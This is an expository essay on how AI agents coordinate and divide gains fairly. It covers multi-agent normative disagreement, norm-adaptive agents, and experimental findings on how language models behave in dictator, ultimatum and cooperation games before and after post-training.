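All of these standards are impartial, meaning that swapping the agents' names would not change the ranking. Impartiality rules out some outcomes. For example, if one equilibrium gave the agents 15 and 10 and the other gave them 1 and 11, no impartial standard would select the second. But impartiality doesn't determine the choice between B and S. If the first agent's designer chose total payoff and the second's chose the worse-off agent's payoff, the first agent would play B, the second would play S, and both would get nothing. They would also get nothing if the designers' choices were swapped, because each agent would give way to the other. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

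The researchers trained agents in four environments, using two methods. One, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, trains an agent to cooperate according to a given welfare function and to punish a partner that departs from it. The other, LOLA, has no welfare function, and each agent only takes into account how its own behaviour will affect what the other learns. The researchers then paired agents from separate training runs.

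Separately trained agents still cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a coin-collecting game with one obvious way to cooperate. In the B-or-S game and a more complicated coin game, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they shared a welfare function, and much worse if they didn't. The LOLA agents had the same problem even though they had no built-in standard. Some pairs had settled on B and others on S, so agents from different pairs clashed. Conventions that agents reach through self-interested learning can therefore be just as incompatible as standards that designers choose for them.

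Agents trained with the same welfare function may still learn different conventions. Some agents trained to maximise the total payoff in the B-or-S game learned to play S instead, and Stastny and colleagues discarded them. A company that did not notice such a failure might deploy an agent that clashes with others trained for the same goal.

Research from 2026 has added new standards of fairness but has not reconciled them. In the B-or-S game, Zhang and colleagues' reward for equal payoffs would favour S, while Xu and colleagues' product would favour the coin toss. Demir and colleagues' comparison of each agent's payoff with its own best and worst would also favour the coin toss, at least if the worst is zero. Each standard is reasonable, but companies that adopted different ones would have the problem Stastny and colleagues describe.

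### Adapting to another standard

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a "norm-adaptive" agent, which has a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of a single one. The agent starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following another from the set, the agent chooses again at random, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. In the B-or-S game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no welfare function in common.

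They also tested these agents in the more complicated coin game. Two coins appear at a time. The agents can collect one only by stepping on it together, and only the agent of the matching colour can collect the other. Always taking the joint coin gives the largest total reward but benefits one agent more. Under a standard that penalises inequality, the less favoured agent should therefore sometimes take its own coin. The scores below run from about zero, when cooperation fails, to 1, when the outcome is the best possible by at least one of the two standards.

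| First agent follows | Partner follows total | Partner penalises inequality | Partner accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Total with a penalty for inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A partner that accepted either standard raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69. But the pair that scored 0.12 scored 0.92 when the agents swapped standards, probably because the clash occurs only when the less favoured agent is the one that penalises inequality. It then sometimes takes its own coin, which its partner mistakes for cheating and punishes. With the standards swapped, the less favoured agent leaves its own coin alone, so its partner has no reason to punish it.

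Flexible agents have a weakness, however, because a partner can exploit them by being inflexible. Suppose the first agent accepts either standard in the B-or-S game and the second insists on helping the worst-off. They will end up at S, where the first gets 2, though it could have had 4 from a more accommodating partner. Each designer therefore has a reason to allow only the standard that suits them. If two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on B or S, the designers' choice looks like this:

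| | Second agent is flexible | Second agent insists on S |
|---|---|---|
| First agent is flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| First agent insists on B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each designer does best by insisting while the other gives way, and both do worst if both insist. This is a game of chicken. It has two equilibria in which one side insists and the other gives way, so the designers face the same kind of bargaining problem their agents were supposed to solve. Stubbornness worked in Torsell's model because partners gave way, and it would work here for the same reason, except when two stubborn agents met.

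Stastny and colleagues show that better communication between the agents cannot remove this trade-off. Suppose the first agent insists on B and the second on S, but they reach a compromise. If the compromise gave the first agent more than 2, it would do better by insisting on B than by accepting S, so the second agent's strategy would reward it for insisting. If the compromise gave the second agent more than 1, the first agent's strategy would likewise reward the second for insisting on S. Agents that nobody can exploit can therefore get at most 2 and 1 when their standards conflict. That is better than nothing, but agreeing on either B or S would give one agent more and the other no less.

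## Where does the fairness of language models come from?

Stastny and colleagues' agents had no standard of fairness until a designer chose one for them. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a huge amount of human writing before it divides anything with anyone, and that writing is full of wage disputes, divorce settlements and arguments over sharing food. Neither account fits the model neatly, because its idea of fairness was neither reached through bargaining nor inborn.

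### Two stages of training

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of a text. Its internal numbers start out random, and nothing in its design concerns fairness. But to predict how a story about two brothers and an inheritance continues, it has to learn what people expect and resent. Developers call the model at the end of this stage a base model.

A base model's ideas of fairness come entirely from text that people wrote, so they resemble cultural inheritance more than instinct. Getting good deals for earlier models played no part in spreading them. But a child usually grows up among people with roughly similar standards, whereas the training text includes the standards of both trade unionists and loan sharks. A base model learns to continue text written from either point of view, so it can reproduce many norms without being committed to any of them.

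The second stage, post-training, narrows this down. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains the main methods. In instruction tuning, the model learns from instructions paired with example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank answers, a reward model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles, then trains on the revisions.

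Post-training resembles partner choice in that people reward the answers they like. But they reward the model for being helpful, and a model that insisted on half of everything would gain nothing. So if post-training shapes a model's sense of fairness, we should expect the model to be generous to others and to demand little for itself.

### Offers and refusals

The dictator game is a good test of generosity because the recipient must accept whatever the dictator gives. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, divide 100 units with an anonymous recipient. The model gave away 46.4 per cent on average, while human dictators give about 28 per cent. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models also gave more than people.

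In the ultimatum game, models' offers are closer to human ones. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Anthropic's Claude models offered 40 to 50 per cent of the sum, compared with a human average of 40 per cent, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. In the Nash demand game, the Claude models claimed only 32 to 41 per cent. These claims are more modest than fairness requires, since two players who each claim 41 per cent leave 18 per cent unclaimed.

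Responders are often undemanding too. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, every model except DeepSeek would accept lower offers than people would. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Google's Gemma accepted any positive offer, but its weight for aversion to being ahead was about 0.54. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a dictator with that weight splits the money equally. Gemma doesn't fit their assumption that nobody minds being ahead more than being behind.

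Children show the opposite pattern. In Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues' study, they came to refuse the smaller share in more societies than they came to refuse the larger share. If people are born disliking having less than others and are taught to dislike having more, then Gemma has only the taught part, as we would expect if it learned fairness from text and from people's ratings.

Llama-3.3-70B, a larger Meta model, instead refuses offers below about 30 per cent, which corresponds to a weight of 0.75 on being behind. This makes it nearly as demanding as the Swedish twins in Wallace and colleagues' study, who demanded about a third on average. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises several studies in which models rejected low offers unless the prompt told them to act as purely rational maximisers.

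### Paying to punish

Some models are much stricter about unfairness between other people. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 simulated agents running on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 or DeepSeek-R1. Each participant saw one player divide 30 points with another, either evenly or unevenly, up to a split of 20 to 10. The participant had 10 points of their own and could wipe out the divider's earnings at a loss of between 0 and 9 points.

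People punished more often when the division was more unequal and less often when punishing cost more. The models accepted a 15 to 15 split but punished a 16 to 14 split almost as readily as a 20 to 10 split, and the cost of punishing affected most of them less than it affected people. DeepSeek-R1's odds of punishing were about 45 times a person's, and o3-mini's were about 12 times. GPT-3.5 punished more often when punishing cost more.

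The models enforced a rule of equal division more rigidly than people do. A dislike of unequal outcomes can't explain their punishments, because punishing a split of 16 to 14 leaves the two players with 0 and 14, which widens the gap from 2 points to 14. Even punishing a split of 20 to 10 leaves the gap unchanged.

The researchers argue that something like emotion drives the models' choices. The agents punished more often when they were asked to rate how pleasant or unpleasant they found each division. People did too, but the effect was larger in three of the four models than in people. This shows that the ratings influence the choice, but not that the models feel anything. A model picks its next words based on the words before them, so once it has written a very negative rating, a choice to punish becomes a more natural continuation. The agents were also playing particular people, because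 each one's prompt included a human participant's age, gender and scores on tests of traits such as sensitivity to injustice.

### Is there a fairness disposition inside the model?

As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which determine its next word. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of changing how Llama-3.3-70B responds to ultimatum offers. The first is to change the prompt. The second is to strengthen a feature related to altruism, using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features people can label. The third is to train a probe, a simple classifier that learns how the activations differ when the model accepts and when it refuses, and then to push the activations toward accepting or refusing.

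When the prompt told the model to be altruistic, it accepted offers of 10 out of 100. With worked examples in the prompt, the lowest offer it accepted ranged from about 10 to 40, depending on how many of the examples showed a player accepting. The probe could move this minimum between 30 and 60. Changing activations gave much finer control than prompting in a gambling task, but the advantage was smaller in the ultimatum game, where good prompts also worked well.

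Researchers can change what the model will accept without changing the prompt, which is good evidence of an internal mechanism but weaker evidence of a fairness disposition. Fan and colleagues labelled every accepted offer as high altruism and every refusal as low altruism, but a completely selfish responder would also accept every offer. The model also tends to accept large offers and refuse small ones, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise good offers. Any fairness disposition the model has is not very firm, since a few examples in the prompt can greatly change the minimum offer it accepts.

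Zhang and colleagues' study of Llama-3.1-8B provides better evidence. They recorded the difference between the model's activations when a prompt described the model as generous and when a prompt described it as selfish. They then added this difference to the activations while the model played other games with a neutral prompt. This made the model offer more in the ultimatum game, but it also raised the smallest offer the model would accept. A standard of equal shares would raise both, whereas simple kindness should have lowered the minimum, as the altruistic prompt did in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

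Zhang and colleagues also looked at which words the relevant features made more likely. For about a third of the features related to strategy, these were words such as "split" and "equal", and for the rest they were words such as "zero" and "minimal". The model can evidently play fairly or selfishly, as we would expect if it learned from the writing of both fair and selfish people. The study doesn't show which stage of training makes fair play the default, because it used only the post-trained version of the model.

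### Before and after post-training

Differences between companies suggest that post-training matters. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma experiments, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over several generations. All these models learned from large amounts of human text, so the text alone is unlikely to explain such different results. But the models also differ in size and design, and companies keep many details of their training secret.

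A better test is to compare the same model before and after post-training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares how well 120 such pairs predicted 10,050 human decisions in games. In one game, people took turns proposing how to divide a sum that lost value with each round of delay. In games with several rounds, the base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The post-trained models did better on one-off games and on the opening round of longer ones.

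Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts models away from how people actually behave and towards how people think they should behave. This fits the generous dictators, who give close to half, the share most people would approve of. It also suggests that base models already know a good deal about how people retaliate and hold out for better terms, which they must have learned from text. But a model that can predict how people play a game may not play it that way itself.

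*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small open models at three stages of training: base, after instruction tuning, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played 200 rounds together in several games where cooperation helps the group but can leave the individual worse off. In one game, players could give up some of their own payoff to benefit two others. Base models did so about 54 per cent of the time, instruction-tuned models about 14 per cent and the final versions about 10 per cent.

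If post-training simply made models nicer, these figures should have risen. However, the base models' cooperation may not be good evidence that they were nice. They paid 54 per cent of the time when the total benefit to others was 2.4 times the cost, and equally often when it was only 1.1 times the cost. A player who ignored the payoffs and chose almost at random would behave in much the same way. Post-training may have made the models more selfish by teaching them to take the cost of paying into account.

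The post-trained models also cooperated less when they saw more of the past. Showing models the last forty rounds instead of the last two lowered cooperation by about 8 percentage points after instruction tuning and 11 in the final versions, compared with about 1 in the base models. These results show that a model can give sensible answers about cooperation and still fail to sustain it. They don't show whether post-training also makes a model's offers less fair, because the games involve contributing to a group rather than dividing a sum.

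### Models that bargain

Language-model agents became less fair as they bargained in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), which had them play ten rounds of the ultimatum game. Their offers averaged 40 per cent at first, about the same as people's, but had fallen to 26.9 per cent by the tenth round. Responders refused 19 per cent of offers in the seventh round but only about 2 per cent at the end, when offers were lowest. If bargaining produces fairness, repeated bargaining should have made the offers fairer or at least kept them fair. Zheng and colleagues' Q-learners did reach equal shares by trial and error, but they had millions of rounds in which to learn that refusing is worthwhile.

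Models also differ in why they keep to a bargain. Affonso's prisoner's dilemma lasted ten rounds, so nobody could punish a player for cheating in the last one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth round and never in the tenth. It behaved like someone who keeps agreements only to secure future ones, as in Hobbes's answer to the Foole. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with the usual 10 to 20 per cent for people. Affonso suggests that this model may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may not have thought through what the last round implies.

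In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people mostly proposed exchanges that were fair to both sides, while agents based on GPT-4o made concessions to get their proposals accepted. The agents still earned about as much as people, so comparing earnings alone would not have revealed the difference.

Developers can change this by rewarding models for what they gain in a negotiation. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes small models trained first to imitate example negotiations and then with rewards. In a buying and selling task, the reward stage made them use phrases such as "final offer" more often, in 13.3 per cent of messages, and the share of negotiations that ended without a deal fell from 4.5 to 0.5 per cent. The models had learned to commit themselves to a position, which can win them a fair or unfair share.

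Rewards can also make a model less willing to refuse a deal. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), models learned from examples to be selective about deals, then became less selective when trained on rewards. The reward was zero both for walking away from a bad deal and for accepting one at a loss, so a model had no reason to walk away. A designer who wants a model to insist on a fair share has to reward refusing a bad deal more than accepting it.

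Unequal bargaining positions seem to affect models less than people, though the evidence is limited. Taking away a recipient's right to refuse is the simplest way to weaken their position. It turns the ultimatum game into the dictator game, in which people give much less. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, GPT and DeepSeek gave more than people as dictators but did not offer measurably more as ultimatum proposers. Removing the right to refuse therefore probably reduced the models' giving less than it reduced people's, which suggests that the models were following a rule of sharing and not simply avoiding rejection.

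But a right to refuse is only one kind of bargaining power. In both games, a player who gets no deal has nothing to fall back on, so neither game can test whether models treat a better outside option as grounds for a larger share. Roberts-Gaal and colleagues' comparison of bargains with donations would be a good test, because a model that follows a fixed equal-shares rule would choose the same split in both cases.

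### Famous games and changeable answers

The ultimatum game is so well known that a model may simply be repeating what it has learned about the game. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models, like people, refused more low offers after researchers induced sadness or disgust. The paper suggests that the models may have learned this pattern from published descriptions of the human results. Fan and colleagues' findings also support this explanation. While Llama-3.3-70B processed an offer, its most active features included one for game theory, and a less active one concerned descriptions of research studies.

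Repeating published results can't fully explain the model's fairness, though. The model gave 46 per cent in the dictator game, whereas one that copied what people do would give about 28 per cent. It seems to have learned what people approve of as well as what they do. Researchers could test this further with unfamiliar division problems that have no published results.

A more serious doubt is that small changes in the prompt can greatly change a model's choices. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), GPT-4o played several versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. In one version, rewording the instructions reduced how often it made a particular choice from 100 per cent to 2 per cent. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) found that models strongly preferred fairness in dictator games, but that the system prompt, the background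 instructions a developer gives a model, also had a large effect.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, play a prisoner's dilemma with penalties. If both players chose A, each got a penalty of 6, and if both chose B, the cooperative choice, each got 2. If they chose differently, the one who chose A got 0 and the other got 10. Multiplying all the penalties by the same number leaves the incentives unchanged, but it changed how often the models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models. The effect also depended on whether the prompt was in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic.

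Surprisingly, when no penalty was greater than 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. They may have treated the penalties as rewards. If higher numbers were better, B would always give the player more (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), so a selfish player would choose B, and A would be the cooperative choice. This would explain the reversal, but not why Claude and Gemini behaved as expected when the numbers were larger. If the models did treat penalties as rewards, their choices are weak evidence of how cooperative they are.

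A model's statements about fairness may differ from its behaviour. Fan and colleagues warn that a model's explanation of its choice may be a justification it generates afterwards. A model that recommends equal shares in a single answer may still reach an unequal split after ten rounds of bargaining, as did the agents whose offers fell to 26.9 per cent.

### Agreement as a design goal

Levine and colleagues propose giving AI systems a clearer standard by extending resource-rational contractualism from people to machines. A system would approximate the agreement that those affected by a decision would reach, with the same kinds of shortcut that people use. Levine and colleagues regard instruction tuning and learning from human feedback as stores of past judgments, which a system can apply to similar cases. When something new and important comes up, it could ask the people involved. One version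 of the proposal measures how good an arrangement is by the Nash product and tells the system to choose whichever method gives the highest expected value of

product of everyone's gains − cost of using the method

The result of this formula depends on the units used to measure people's gains. Suppose a rule leads to a product of 100, with a deduction of 1 for applying it, while an imagined negotiation leads to 110, with a deduction of 15. The rule scores higher, by 99 to 95. If we measure one person's gains in units half the size, the products double and the negotiation scores higher, by 205 to 199, although nothing real has changed. Nash's own solution does not depend on the units, so designers would need to agree on a common scale before making the deductions. Like the Nash solution, the formula also favours those who already have better alternatives. Levine and colleagues require agreements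 to be free of deception, manipulation and coercion, but a tenant with nowhere else to go can be in a weak position even if nobody has deceived or coerced her.
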